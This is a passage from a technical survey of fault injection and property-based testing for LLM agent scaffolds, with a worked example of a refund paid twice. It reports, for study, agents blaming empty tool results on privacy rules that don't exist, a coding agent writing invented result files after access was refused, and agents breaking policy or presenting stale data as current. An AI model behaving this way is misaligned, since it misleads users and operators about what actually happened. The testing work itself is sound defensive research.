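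Here g is the fault, such as a function that replaces a current figure with an old one. If the agent behaves differently, the altered reply is the likely cause. ReliabilityBench can alter several replies in one run. This helps a tester estimate how often an agent handles unreliable tools successfully, but makes it harder to find the fault that broke a particular run. AgentCheck can add a third run, which repeats the same fault with a proposed fix in place.

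The other replies stay constant only while the agent keeps making the same calls, and any new call goes to the real tool. This can mislead a tester checking effects. Suppose the normal run creates a file, and the second run replaces the tool's reply with "permission denied". Unless the tester resets the system between runs, a real lookup will find the file that the agent supposedly couldn't create. Mazumder and Lia recommend using the software only with read-only or isolated tools.

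Five agent configurations each ran 120 scenarios, ten for each of 12 faults. The best configuration passed 105 and the worst 77. Together they passed 92% of the scenarios with explicit tool errors and 92% of those with malicious content, but only 47.5% of those with bad data returned without an error. In one scenario, a user asks for India's current population and the tool returns the 2011 census figure of 1.21 billion. Three configurations presented that figure as current, even though the tool's reply included the year.

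Mazumder and Lia then added automatic retries to the weakest configuration, which used Llama 3.3 70B. With retries, it passed all ten timeout scenarios, up from three, but only three stale-data scenarios, down from four. It also passed all ten "permission denied" scenarios, up from three. This last gain is probably a side effect of injecting single faults, because the fault blocks only one call and the retry goes through. In practice, a missing permission usually stays missing, so the retry would fail too.

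### Persistent tool faults

*Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) bases its mixture of faults on 57,240 discussions of bugs and code changes from 1,774 public repositories of MCP servers, to make the mixture more realistic. The researchers used GPT-4o to classify the discussions, then set their injector's probabilities based on the results. Permanent faults make up 91.3% of the mixture, and explicit errors make up 71.2%. As the researchers acknowledge, developers are more likely to report a permanent bug than a brief glitch, so the mixture works better as a stress test than as an estimate of what agents encounter.

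The experiment covered 25 tasks in three agent frameworks with two open-weight models, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, for a total of 1,350 runs, including fault-free ones. A language model scored task completion out of 10, and the average score fell from 8.08 without faults to 3.23 with them.

The larger model did not keep a larger share of its fault-free score than the smaller one. The estimated difference was −0.009, but the 95% interval runs from −0.39 to 0.37, so a substantial effect in either direction remains possible. The larger model also encountered more faults per run, 4.6 on average against 3.9. The experiment gives no evidence that a larger model copes better with faults, but it covers only two models from one family and can't settle the question.

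A low score in this experiment doesn't necessarily indicate a safety problem. When a tool fails on every call, the best an agent can do may be to report the failure, which leaves the task incomplete. A high score can also be misleading. One agent converted units from memory instead of using the conversion tool, and the judge gave it 9.3 for task completion and 1.2 for tool choice.

Like ReliabilityBench, the injector creates errors and lost replies without contacting the server, so neither tool can produce a case where a charge goes through but the reply is lost. Only 9 of the 1,905 faults that struck were temporary or intermittent.

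In an earlier experiment, *ChaosLLM* (Iannillo, 2025) tested three OpenAI models on five simple tasks, with faults that lasted for the whole run. When a tool returned obvious nonsense, agents still answered correctly in 37 of 45 runs, often by ignoring the tool. When the tool's answer was only slightly wrong, they answered correctly in 20 of 45. The paper's text reports 26 confident wrong answers in this second group, but its table adds up to 24.

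When a tool stopped responding, 28 of 45 runs exceeded the time limit. In every successful run, the agent had never called the unresponsive tool. These runs don't test recovery, so testers should count the faults agents encountered, not just the faults planned.

### Empty results and invented privacy rules

A tool can also report success but return nothing useful. In *Guardrails as Scapegoats*, Singh (2026) had business tools return a success code with an empty list, a null value, an unknown error message or a record containing only an identifier. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and two Llama 3 models then answered 30 ordinary requests, and another model classified the answers.

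Singh looked for answers that blamed the failure on a policy or privacy rule that didn't exist. With neutral instructions, the classifying model flagged one of 396 valid answers (0.25%), and that one blamed the limits of the agent's functions, not a policy. When Singh told the models to prioritise privacy and not to share restricted information, the number rose to 15 of 380 (3.95%), and nine of the 15 concerned a tool for medical records. In one case, a user asked for a patient's allergies and the agent blamed "privacy and security protocols", although the tool had returned no usable data.

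The rate is low and the models are old, but this kind of error would be hard to notice. An operator who counts refusals would record a safe refusal while the database connection stayed broken. A checker can flag the error by comparing the agent's explanation with the tool's reply.

Singh also classes 56.6% of the answers given under neutral instructions as fabrications, which is less convincing. In one example, the tool returned a null value and the agent answered that no profile data was available for the user. The agent should have mentioned a possible fault, but it didn't invent a profile.

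### Messages between agents

In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) altered messages in teams of agents working on 100 tasks. In the simplest team, a planner sends a request to a worker, the worker passes its evidence to a verifier, and a fourth agent makes the final decision. Faults could target the request, the worker's tool results, or the handoff of evidence. In the main experiment, 15,882 of the planned faults reached their target, and 80.2% of the affected runs failed.

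Failed runs were more likely to continue without any immediate sign of trouble when a message was incomplete than when it was lost. Among 8,335 failed runs with complete records, 20.7% continued this way. The share was 76.2% when the fault removed part of a message, and zero when the handoff of evidence was late or never arrived.

Team structure had a much larger effect than the model. Under faults, the simple chain completed 3.3% of its tasks, while a "flat" team completed 53.0%. The flat team has the same chain, but the worker also sends its evidence directly to the deciding agent, and the injector leaves this second copy intact. A fault that damaged both copies would presumably remove the advantage. In matched runs, switching to the flat team rescued 19.3% to 27.0% of failures, and switching the model rescued 0.2% to 4.5%.

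A team can also recover if it gets another chance to collect the same information. Zhou and colleagues dropped a tool result in 110 runs of teams without the second route, on tasks in the administration pages of an online shop. The agents later obtained another table in 82 of these runs, and 74 of those succeeded. The other 28 runs all failed.

The researchers also created faults in the network. Duplicate packets didn't directly reach the agents as duplicate messages, but a retry by the software consistently produced a duplicate message. A tester checking for repeated actions should therefore repeat the whole request.

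Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026) define faults more broadly. Their 15 types include unsupported assumptions and plans that call nonexistent tools. A model can produce both without any outside failure, so a test of the scaffold should treat them as model replies the scaffold must handle rather than as failures in its environment.

### Processes, storage and approvals

Unlike the faults above, a crash may not be visible to the agent. The process ends, and the new one has only what the old one saved. Bernstein's *Chaos engineering*, the manual for a program that coordinates several agents, describes commands that simulate an agent crashing during a task, a file disappearing from its working folder and a full disk. The result of a crash also depends on whether it happens just before or just after an outside effect, so Xu tested both.

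Xu simulated a storage fault by returning an input/output error to the scaffold's code while it was saving evidence of an action. This runs the real error-handling code, but it can't reproduce everything a failing disk might do, such as storing half an entry.

A tester can make the approval service return "yes" for a request that nobody approved. A scaffold that relies on the service may be unable to detect this. If the checker gets approvals directly from the simulated person, it will still report an unapproved effect, and the tester then has to decide whether the scaffold could have prevented it. Other approval faults test the scaffold more directly. A lost answer must not count as consent, a repeated answer must not authorise a second payment, and an answer that arrives after the person has stopped the turn must not restart it.

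### How an error reaches the model

After a loud fault, the scaffold has to describe the error to the model, and how it does so can change what the model does next. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, tested this with 13 open-weight models of 3 to 70 billion parameters. They scored agents on whether they retried after a temporary failure, corrected a bad argument, and stopped and told the user when they lacked permission. Many models did poorly when the error stayed in the tool's result. Five of the first six models retried after a temporary failure in at most 37% of cases.

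The researchers then had the software add a note that repeated the error and gave one sentence of advice. One version deleted the failed call from the conversation and attached the note to the user's earlier message. With this version, Llama 3.3 70B stopped in only 2% of cases after an error it couldn't fix, compared with 95% when the software changed nothing. Stronger wording didn't help the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, which never stopped in 60 attempts, even when the note included "Do not call any tool again."

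The other version kept the failed call and put the same note in a new user message after it. With this version, Llama 3.3 70B stopped every time. The two larger Llama models accounted for most of the difference between the versions, and without them the average results were almost equal. A developer would therefore need to test the chosen format with each model.

Woo and colleagues built the second version into an inference engine, the program that runs a model. On ToolMaze, a benchmark with faulty tools, it raised success on explicit errors by 14.2 points for models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for models with 32 to 70 billion. It made no measurable difference on Loud/Quiet, another such benchmark. It has to guess an error's type from the error's text, and it gave the right advice for 29.8% of the explicit errors in ToolMaze and no advice for most of the others.

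In another test, a coding agent had to fetch data from a service and save a result. When the service refused access, the agent reported the problem in all 12 runs with the new format. Without the format, it reported the problem in seven of 12 runs and wrote a result file with invented contents in the other five. The sample is small, but a simple invariant would catch this failure: no result file may exist if the service never returned any data.

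### Task success and safety

Most of these experiments score task success or recovery, which can reward a dangerous action. Woo and colleagues count a repeated call as the correct response to a temporary failure, and they tell the model in a note that a retry "is expected to succeed". Their main tests used tools that only read data, so a repeat was harmless. With a payment tool, the same advice could cause a second charge, and the agent would still get credit for recovering. Woo and colleagues recommend giving this advice only for calls that are safe to repeat. Unlike most of these experiments, Xu's counted effects in the outside service.

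An agent can also fail its task without doing anything unsafe. In one AgentCheck scenario, a DeepSeek agent had to create a file, but the injector replaced the tool's reply with "403 Forbidden". The agent checked the folder, read some other files and reported that it lacked the necessary permission. It didn't try to get around the refusal or claim that the file existed. A benchmark that scored agents only on whether they reported success would count this run as a failure.

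The opposite happened in a run by Zhou and colleagues on a task about Reddit. The injector removed three required pieces of evidence from the worker's message, and the verifier accepted the message anyway. This broke the invariant that a verifier accepts only messages with all the required evidence. The agents' final answer was still correct, so a benchmark that compared only the answers would count the run as a success. Zhou and colleagues counted it as a failure because their scoring also requires the evidence.

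Successful runs can break rules even without an injected fault. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) examines 32 airline-service runs in which GPT-5 earned full marks but a language-model judge reported a violation. A closer review confirmed violations in 30 of these runs, including offers of compensation that the airline's policy didn't permit. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) reports a less serious violation that Claude often committed, sending text to the customer and calling a tool in the same message. The rules of τ²-bench forbid this, but its scoring doesn't penalize it.

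How often a successful run contains a violation depends partly on the scoring. In *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (2026), 71 of 570 successful runs on AgentDojo contained a violation, compared with one of 152 on the airline tasks of τ²-bench. The τ²-bench score compares the final database with the expected one, so a forbidden change to a record often makes the task fail. But this comparison can miss a violation if the agent makes the correct change before the customer approves it.

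## Generating test cases with a scripted model

A safety invariant for a scaffold has to hold whatever the model replies, so testing it doesn't require a real model. A scripted model can return any reply immediately, and the tester can search replies and fault schedules together for a combination that breaks the invariant. Most fault-injection experiments instead run a real model and measure how it responds. This shows how often agents fail, but it finds scaffold defects slowly. For example, if a scaffold pays twice only when the model repeats a request after a timeout, a tester may need many runs to see that combination.

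Software engineers call such a stand-in a mock. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (Kohl, Kruse and colleagues, 2026) describes how engineers at BMW and Amazon use mocked models to make tests repeatable, then check the record of each run for the right tool calls. The engineers write each reply by hand for a situation they have thought of. A generator can also produce situations nobody thought of, as QuickCheck does when it generates lists.

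### What the generator produces

The scripted model replaces the model provider and answers in the provider's message format, so the scaffold's own parsing code runs too. Most of its replies should be valid tool calls. If half were malformed and the scaffold ended the turn at the first malformed one, fewer than one run in a thousand would complete ten steps, and the test would hardly ever reach the code that handles a timeout late in a task. With 95% valid replies, about 60% of runs would complete ten steps.

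The other replies contain mistakes that a scaffold has to survive:

| Generated reply | Example | What the scaffold must not do |
|---|---|---|
| Valid call at a bad moment | A second refund request after a timeout | Pay more than a person approved |
| Malformed argument | The amount is missing, or is the text "forty" | Guess a value and run the call |
| Repeated or blank id | Two calls that both have the id c1 | Attach a result to the wrong call |
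| Cut-off reply | The text stops after the 4 in "amount: 40" | Complete the call itself and refund 4 |

A fixed list of replies is often too rigid, because the sensible next call depends on the last result. The generator can instead choose among rules such as "repeat the last call that failed", "give up" or "use the order number from the last lookup".

A fake clock replaces the scaffold's timers, so the test can skip long waits. The tester also has to reset everything between runs, including the simulated services, the log and the approvals. An approval left over from the previous run could allow a payment that the scaffold should refuse. Joshi gives each run an empty home folder, a fixed time zone and fixed "random" numbers for the retry delays. A separate test confirms that the real clock and network functions are restored afterwards.

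### A refund paid twice

Consider a constructed example. An agent refunds customers, and a person has approved a refund of 40 for order 7. The scaffold handles refund requests like this:

```
refund(call):
    a = an unused approval for call.order and call.amount
    if there is none: return "refused"
    result = bank.pay(call.order, call.amount, key = call.id)
    if result == "paid": mark a as used
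    return result
```

The code looks safe. It checks the approval, uses it only once, and sends an idempotency key. But the key is the id of the tool call, and a new tool call normally has a new id. This test can find the problem:

```
test(seed):
    reset the bank, the scaffold's files and the clock
    approve a refund of 40 for order 7
    replies = generate_replies(seed)
    faults  = generate_faults(seed)
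    run the scaffold with replies and faults
    at every point of the history:
        check that bank.total(order 7) <= 40
```

Sooner or later, the generator produces this history:

1. The scripted model requests the refund in a call with the id c1.
2. The bank pays 40 under the key c1. The total is 40.
3. The fault injector discards the bank's reply. The scaffold reports a timeout to the model, and the approval stays unused.
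4. The scripted model requests the same refund in a call with the id c2.
5. The bank has never seen the key c2, so it pays another 40. The total is 80.

The violation occurs only with both the fault and the second request. If the bank's reply arrives, the scaffold marks the approval as used and rejects the second request. If the reply is lost but the model does not send a second request, the total stays at 40.

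### Shrinking the failure

The first failing run is rarely this short. It might contain 30 model replies about five orders, with six faults. The test tool shrinks it by removing replies and faults for as long as the total for order 7 still exceeds 40:

```
approve a refund of 40 for order 7
model requests refund(order 7, 40)    # bank pays, reply lost
model requests refund(order 7, 40)
```

This leaves one logical operation and one fault, and a developer can see at once that the two requests must have had different keys.

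Shortening a failing run requires stable names for faults. If the schedule specifies "lose the reply to the ninth tool call", removing an earlier call moves the fault to a different call, and the failure may disappear. "Lose the reply to the first payment for order 7" still refers to the same event after other calls are removed. The tool should also check that the shorter run violates the same invariant, since it may otherwise reproduce an unrelated bug.

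A scripted model makes shrinking practical, because a real one might change its replies as soon as the tool removed part of the conversation.

### Counting the fault schedules

Suppose the complete agent makes three calls: it looks up the order, pays the refund and emails the customer. On the first attempt, each call either works normally or suffers one of five faults:

- The request never arrives.
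- The reply is lost after the service has acted.
- The service returns an error without acting.
- The service acts but returns an error.
- The network delivers the request twice.

Each call therefore has six possibilities, which gives 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 schedules. Only 1 + 3 × 5 = 16 of them contain at most one fault. For n calls and f fault types, the numbers are

(f + 1)ⁿ in all, and 1 + nf with at most one fault.

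With ten calls and five fault types, there are more than 60 million possible schedules, but only 51 have at most one fault and 1,176 have at most two. A tester can run every schedule with at most one fault, even for a fairly long task, then add those with two faults and sample the rest at random.

The refund bug appears when the bank pays but the scaffold gets no confirmation. Two of the five faults cause this. If the scripted model repeats every failed call, the total refunded reaches 80 in 72 of the 216 schedules, and in two of the 16 schedules with at most one fault. If the scripted model always gives up after a failure, none of the 216 schedules breaks the rule. A tester who used only this second script could run every schedule and wrongly conclude that the scaffold was safe.

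Injecting one fault at a time won't find every bug. For example, after a payment times out, a scaffold might ask the bank whether it went through, and pay again if that lookup also fails. Triggering the double payment would then take two faults, a lost reply and a failed lookup.

### The repaired scaffold

The repair changes one line. The key now comes from the approval rather than the tool call:

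```
    result = bank.pay(call.order, call.amount, key = a.id)
```

On the second request after the lost reply, the scaffold finds the same unused approval and sends the same key. The bank returns its first result again, so the total refunded stays at 40. If the scripted model repeats failed calls, all 216 schedules end with exactly one refund of 40. If it gives up instead, the total never exceeds 40. The scaffold also pays the customer in the fault-free run, so it doesn't pass simply by never issuing refunds.

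The same change fixes a bug that occurs without any fault. Suppose a person approves refunds for orders 7 and 8, and the model gives both calls the id c1. The old scaffold sends both payments under the same key. A bank that identifies duplicates by key alone would return "paid" for order 8 without paying anything, and the scaffold would mark the approval as used. This doesn't violate the limit on the total, so the tester needs a second invariant: the scaffold may record a refund as paid only if the bank's ledger contains it.

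The repaired scaffold passes when the simulated bank keeps keys forever. But if the tester makes the bank delete keys after 24 hours and moves the fake clock forward 25 hours between the two requests, the total reaches 80 again. Whether this matters depends on how long the real bank keeps its keys.

### Tests of real scaffolds

The 44% average for developers' own tests measures only the share of lines of model-dependent code that they run. A test can run a faulty line and still pass, so Xiong and colleagues also measured mutation scores. A tool makes small artificial changes to the code, and the mutation score is the share of changes that cause at least one test to fail. The average across the ten agents was 33.6%, ranging from 3.6% for RD-Agent to 70.9% for Kimi Code.

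The researchers also examined 700 points where this code chooses between paths. The existing tests never reached half of them. The tests covered every outcome at 38% of the points that handle tool calls, but at only 14% of those that coordinate the agent's work and 18% of those that handle error recovery, such as deciding whether to repeat a payment.

All ten projects use mocks, so mocks alone don't ensure good coverage. Kimi Code, which had the highest coverage (93% of the model-dependent lines), has reusable fake models, scripted reply generators and local servers that imitate a provider. OpenClaw's mocks are less systematic, and its tests cover 57% of those lines. The researchers chose to compare these two projects after seeing the scores, so the comparison suggests but doesn't prove that more systematic mocks improve coverage.

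Xiong and colleagues then built HarnessTester, which uses a language model to write tests for uncovered code. It tries to set up valid situations rather than generate random replies. To do this, it follows the scaffold's contracts, the assumptions that one part of the program makes about data from another. For example, a tool result must carry the id of the call that produced it. The language model can look up the relevant definitions in the code before it writes a test.

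The researchers tested this approach on 250 bugs that developers had already fixed in these projects. They gave each test-writing tool the location of the bug but no description of it. HarnessTester caught 43, compared with two for the best general-purpose tool and 15 for a version of HarnessTester without the contracts. The contracts help, but HarnessTester still missed 83% of the bugs even when directed to the right functions.

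HarnessTester also found the 122 bugs in recent versions of these projects. Developers confirmed 69 of the 88 new bugs. Another 11 were in Roo Code, whose repository no longer accepted reports. One confirmed bug breaks the rule about credentials. Browser Use, which lets agents operate a web browser, removes secrets from the history it saves, but it missed a secret in a list inside another list. The test put a fake key there and found it in the saved file.

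### Joshi's test method

Joshi's method for testing a scaffold has these steps:

1. State the invariant as a sentence that a test can check.
2. Build a scripted provider, a fake clock and a fault relay, which is a program between the scaffold and a real provider that can delay, cut or replace replies.
3. Record what the scaffold does in every scenario, including its requests, log entries and exit codes.
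4. Plant small mistakes in a copy of the code until the recording reveals each one.
5. Run everything three times and confirm that the recordings are identical to the byte.
6. Only then change the scaffold, and investigate any difference in the recording.

In the fault tests, each case is a short script with one answer per request. The script can specify an error, a connection that stalls or breaks after a chosen number of pieces, no reply, or a person pressing stop. The 150 cases produced 187 runs across four message formats, but 114 runs used the same format, so the other three have been tested much less.

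The planted mistakes are a manual version of mutation testing. Joshi changed a retry limit from four to three, and the recording revealed the change. Swapping the order of two parallel results changed 20 of the recording's entries. Joshi also found that the tests reached all 62 exit points in the function that runs a turn, and that the fault cases alone reached 61. A separate group of 65 scripted scenarios reached only 16.

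Getting three identical runs is surprisingly hard. If a scaffold stores parallel results in the order they finish, the recording changes from run to run. If two parts of the program use different time zones, a test can fail only around midnight. Joshi therefore recommends running each scenario three to five times, including across midnight.

The fault relay tests the scaffold with real waiting times because it doesn't use the fake clock. In one scenario, the relay reported an overload for every request. The scaffold gave up after about 260 seconds, but its screen showed a stop time about five minutes later. The scaffold had two limits, five rounds of waiting and a ten-minute deadline, but the screen showed only the deadline.

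Joshi also lists what each kind of test misses:

| Kind of test | What it misses |
|---|---|
| Table of inputs and expected decisions | Cases not in the table, and decisions made elsewhere in the code |
| Scripted provider | Real timing, real error messages and the habits of real models |
| Recording of behaviour | Behaviour that was already wrong, and code that no scenario reaches |
| Check of every registered tool or setting | Dangerous behaviour by a tool that is registered correctly |
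| Attack attempts | Ordinary work that a security fix has broken |
| Check of the screen with a scripted provider | Problems with the real service |
| One run with each family of real models | Faults that a tester can't cause on demand |

Joshi writes the replies by hand, so the method searches far less widely than a generator would. The sixth step is also untried, because Joshi hasn't yet restructured the scaffold's code with the recording in place.

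### Are generated replies realistic?

A rule that has to hold for every reply fails if one scripted reply breaks it, even if no real model would send that reply. But developers have limited time, and a bug that needs an absurd reply may not be worth fixing.

Bug reports suggest that many odd model replies occur in practice. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary*, read 3,037 reports from the issue trackers of Codex, Gemini-CLI, LangChain and CrewAI. They found 255 bugs that appear only after certain kinds of model reply. In 62 cases, the model called a real tool with an argument that the scaffold handled badly. In 49, the reply didn't fit the expected format. Another 12 involved an empty reply, and 11 involved an invented tool or argument name. These four groups make up 53% of the bugs, and a generator can produce all four kinds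 of reply without information about the agent's task.

An argument that looks ordinary can still cause a bug. In one Gemini-CLI bug, the model wrote a commit message, a short description of a code change, that contained backticks. The scaffold passed it to the command line, which treated the text between the backticks as a command. A generator that puts special characters into ordinary text could find this bug. Joshi suggests testing permission checks by giving the same generated commands to the checker and the real command line and looking for any that they interpret differently.

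Test cases are harder to generate for the largest group in the study, the 67 cases in which the model ignored an instruction but sent a well-formed reply. Of these, 54 produced no error. A scripted model can easily ignore instructions, but the test will find a bug only if the result breaks a rule the tester has defined. In one Codex bug, a helper agent mistook its parent's instructions for its own and started more helpers, which did the same. A scripted model that always requests another helper would expose this bug if the tester has set a limit on how deeply helpers can nest.

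Chen and colleagues counted only bugs that users had noticed and discussed, so their figures don't measure how often each kind of reply occurs, but they do show that such replies occur in practice. The code that receives replies also seems to need more tests. In *Understanding Bugs in Modern Agentic Frameworks*, Zhang, Zhang and Tan (2026) studied 409 fixed bugs from five agent frameworks. The layer connecting the framework to models had the most bugs, 25% of the total, and only 47% of the fixes in that layer came with a test.

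The objection is stronger when a test bypasses part of the scaffold. HarnessTester raised a false alarm when it passed an internet address in square brackets to a function whose caller always removes the brackets first. A tester can avoid most such errors by sending generated replies in the provider's message format, so that every earlier check in the scaffold also runs.

Recorded replies from a real model are realistic but less varied than scripted ones. The 96 replies that Xu reused came from two models and contained only 42 distinct requests.

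A test can also mix scripted and real replies. In one test by Kohl and colleagues, a scripted model greets a driver and checks the car, and a real model takes over when the driver asks for winter tires. For the refund agent, a tester could script the run up to the timeout, then let a real model choose the next step 100 times to measure how often it repeats the request. Kohl and colleagues report only qualitative benefits from their method. They also warn that if a tester replaces every component with a mock, the test no longer shows whether the components work together.

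### Properties that language models write

Someone has to write the invariants, because a generator only produces test cases and can't establish what should be true. Several groups have used language models to write invariants for ordinary programs. Their results show which errors to expect, although they don't come from scaffolds.

In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) had an agent read the code and documentation of 100 Python packages, write properties, test them and report violations. The agent produced 984 bug reports. The researchers reviewed 50 from the 80% that a language model scored highest, and judged 56% to be real bugs and 32% to be worth reporting to developers. The two reviewers often disagreed at first, so these figures are uncertain. Of the 21 reports with the highest possible score, 18 were valid.

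The agent's mistakes were often plausible. For example, it assumed that LookupDict, a class in the requests package, should behave like the built-in Python dictionary it is based on, but a maintainer had already said that this was not the intention. According to Maaz and colleagues, a 2023 study found that only 41% of the tests written by its best model ran without errors and passed.

The same agent had more false alarms on harder programs. Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, used it with Claude Opus 5 on ten programs, including databases and compilers. Of 30 failures they sampled, nine were real bugs (30%, with a 95% interval of 17% to 48%). Four of 30 failures from a simpler tool, which doesn't run its own tests, were real bugs. These were raw test failures, while Maaz and colleagues reviewed finished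 reports from the better-scoring part of the list, so their percentage isn't comparable with this 30%.

Naziri and colleagues filed 180 bug reports, of which 44 matched bugs that other people had reported. Of the remaining 136, developers had confirmed 65, rejected three, and not yet answered the rest. The few rejections suggest that checking a report before filing it removes most false alarms, though the checking takes work.

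Models also miss bugs. *PBT-Bench*, by Jing, Wang and colleagues (2026), contains 365 planted bugs that ordinary random inputs seldom trigger. About a quarter require a particular sequence of calls or a comparison between several runs, as the refund bug does. When instructed to write property-based tests, the models found 42.1% to 83.4% of the bugs. Without those instructions, Claude Opus 4.8 tended to stop after finding one.

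A model finds different bugs depending on what it reads before it writes a property. *Spec-Driven PBT* (Shukla, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 applications that coding agents had built from written product requirements. One testing agent wrote its first rules from the requirements before it looked at the code, and another saw only the code. Of the 169 candidate bugs they found, 70 were found by both agents, 56 only by the first and 43 only by the second.

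An agent that reads only the code can mistake a bug for the intended behaviour. In the refund example, it might see `key = call.id` and write the property "every tool call has its own key", which the broken scaffold satisfies. An agent that started from the rule "never refund more than a person approved" might find the second payment.

In this comparison, a language-model reviewer linked 193 of the first agent's 204 failing tests to a bug, and 186 of the second agent's 193. These rates are much higher than those in the other studies. But the reviewer was Claude Opus 5, which had also written the tests, and people checked only 25 of the candidate bugs. Shukla and colleagues also counted only the failures that remained after the agents had discarded tests they considered faulty.

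All these percentages cover only failing tests. A property that is too weak doesn't make a test fail, so nobody reviews it. Naziri and colleagues give the example of a sorting test that checks only whether the output is in order. A function that loses half the list can still pass. For refunds, the property "every payment matches an approval" allows two payments of 40 under one approval. A tester can catch this by running each new property against the broken refund code with the lost reply and the repeated request. If the property passes while the bank's total is 80, it is too weak.

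## Reproducing a failure when the model's output varies

A test with a scripted model can repeat a failure exactly, because one seed determines the replies, the faults and the clock. A failure that involved a real model is harder to repeat. Suppose the network loses a bank's reply, and an agent requests the refund again and refunds a customer twice. A developer reruns the task with the same fault, but this time the model asks a person for help. The customer gets one refund and the test passes, although nobody has fixed the scaffold.

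The model's choice of words is only one of the things that can change between two runs:

| What varies | Example | How a tester can hold it constant |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | The server picks a different word at random | A fixed seed, if the server supports one |
| Arithmetic | Other users' requests change how the server rounds | A server that always adds numbers in the same order |
| Model version | The provider changes the model or its software | A private copy of both |
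| Tool data | The customer has cancelled the order since yesterday | A simulated service or recorded replies |
| Time | An approval expires overnight | A fake clock |
| Concurrency | Two tools finish in a different order | A simulator that chooses the order |

Companies that run agents for their customers can add more variation of this kind. Since October 30, 2026, OpenAI's hosted agent sessions have shortened long conversations in the background by default, so when the model loses older text may depend on timing. Developers can switch this off. According to Huo and colleagues, current testing frameworks give developers little help with controlling, replaying or even logging the random parts of a run.

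### Sampling and rounding

A language model writes one token at a time. It gives each possible next token i a score yᵢ, and the server turns the scores into probabilities with a setting called the temperature, T:

P(i) = e^(yᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(yⱼ/T)

Suppose that after a timeout only two tokens are possible. One begins a retry and has a score of 2, and the other begins a question to the user and has a score of 1. At a temperature of 1, the model retries 73% of the time. At 0.1, it retries more than 99.99% of the time. At zero, the server takes the token with the highest score, so the same request should produce the same reply.

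It often doesn't, because the scores themselves can change slightly. Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits, so the result of a long addition can depend on its order. Imagine a machine that keeps three significant digits and has to add 100 and four numbers of 0.4:

- If it starts with 100, the first step gives 100.4, which it rounds to 100. The same happens with each of the other small numbers, and the total is **100**.
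- If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 1.6. Adding 100 gives 101.6, which it rounds to **102**.

If this total is the score for retrying and the score for asking is 101, the model asks in the first case and retries in the second. Rounding errors in real models are usually much smaller, so they change the choice only when two tokens are nearly tied. But a long reply contains many choices, and one different token changes the text that all later tokens depend on.

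Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, shows that a model's output usually varies because of changes in batch size, the number of requests that a server processes together. When there are few requests, the server may split a long sum among several cores to keep them busy. This changes the order of the additions, so a user's reply depends on how many other people are using the server. Many engineers have blamed graphics processors, whose cores work in parallel and may finish in a different order each time, but this is not the main cause. The same matrix multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on a graphics processor, gave identical results every time.

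### How much replies vary

Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero to a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

Variation in a model's output can change its answers as well as its wording. In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) ran five models ten times on each of eight multiple-choice tasks, with a temperature of zero and a fixed seed. Accuracy differed by up to 15% between the best and worst runs of the same task. On college mathematics questions with worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4o gave the same answer in all ten runs for only half of the questions. On a navigation task, it gave the same answer every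 time for 99.6% of the questions, although the full text was identical for only 46%.

These models are now old, so the figures don't show how much current ones vary. The figures also come from single questions, not from agents. Longer outputs tended to vary more, which suggests that agents could vary more too. When Atil and colleagues ran the smallest model, Llama 3 8B, on their own hardware without the usual speed optimizations, its results were the same every time, which fits the explanation based on batching.

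In an agent, a different reply can lead to a different tool call, which changes everything the model reads afterwards. But two runs can also take different paths to the same result. Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026), in *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes*, therefore suggest comparing only the properties that later steps use. If π is a function that extracts those properties from a result y, two results are equivalent when

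π(y) = π(y′).

For the refund agent, π could return the total paid for each order and the invariants the run violated. A rerun that pays 80 for order 7 then counts as reproducing the failure, even if the model words its requests differently. Without such a definition, a developer might discard a successful reproduction because the text doesn't match.

### Batch-invariant inference

Thinking Machines Lab removed the variation by rewriting the parts of the server that add long lists of numbers. The new code is batch-invariant, meaning it adds the numbers for a request in the same order no matter how many other requests the server is handling. For example, it always splits a list of 1,000 numbers into three pieces of 256 and one of 232, instead of choosing the sizes to suit the load. With this change, all 1,000 replies about Feynman were identical.

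The change slows the server. In a test with a smaller Qwen3 model, 1,000 replies took 26 seconds with the ordinary software and 42 seconds with the best batch-invariant version. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported an average slowdown of 34.35% for SGLang, an open-source program for running models. LMSYS recommended the mode mainly for debugging. The delay is probably acceptable in scaffold tests, since a developer may otherwise spend hours trying to reproduce a failure.

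The SGLang mode also works when the temperature is above zero. It adjusts each token's score by a pseudorandom amount generated from the seed, then picks the token with the highest adjusted score, so the same input and seed always give the same token. A tester can therefore repeat a run at the temperature the agent uses in production.

The two major open-source servers, SGLang and vLLM, now support this kind of inference on several makes of hardware. SGLang lists six software backends that work with it, including some for Ascend and Intel processors. vLLM's version, documented in *Batch Invariance*, is still in beta and runs on NVIDIA, AMD and Intel processors. Its developers have tested it on models including DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b.

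Even with batch invariance, a reply can still depend on the hardware. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the number and version of the graphics processors can change replies, even at temperature zero. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2026) addresses the differences that remain when the same model runs across a different number of processors. To repeat a run later, a tester should save the hardware set-up and software versions as well as the seed.

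### What a hosted API leaves open

A tester can use these modes only with a model they run themselves or with a provider that offers them. Most agents use a hosted API, where the scaffold sends requests to a company's servers, and the tester can't choose which other requests those servers process at the same time.

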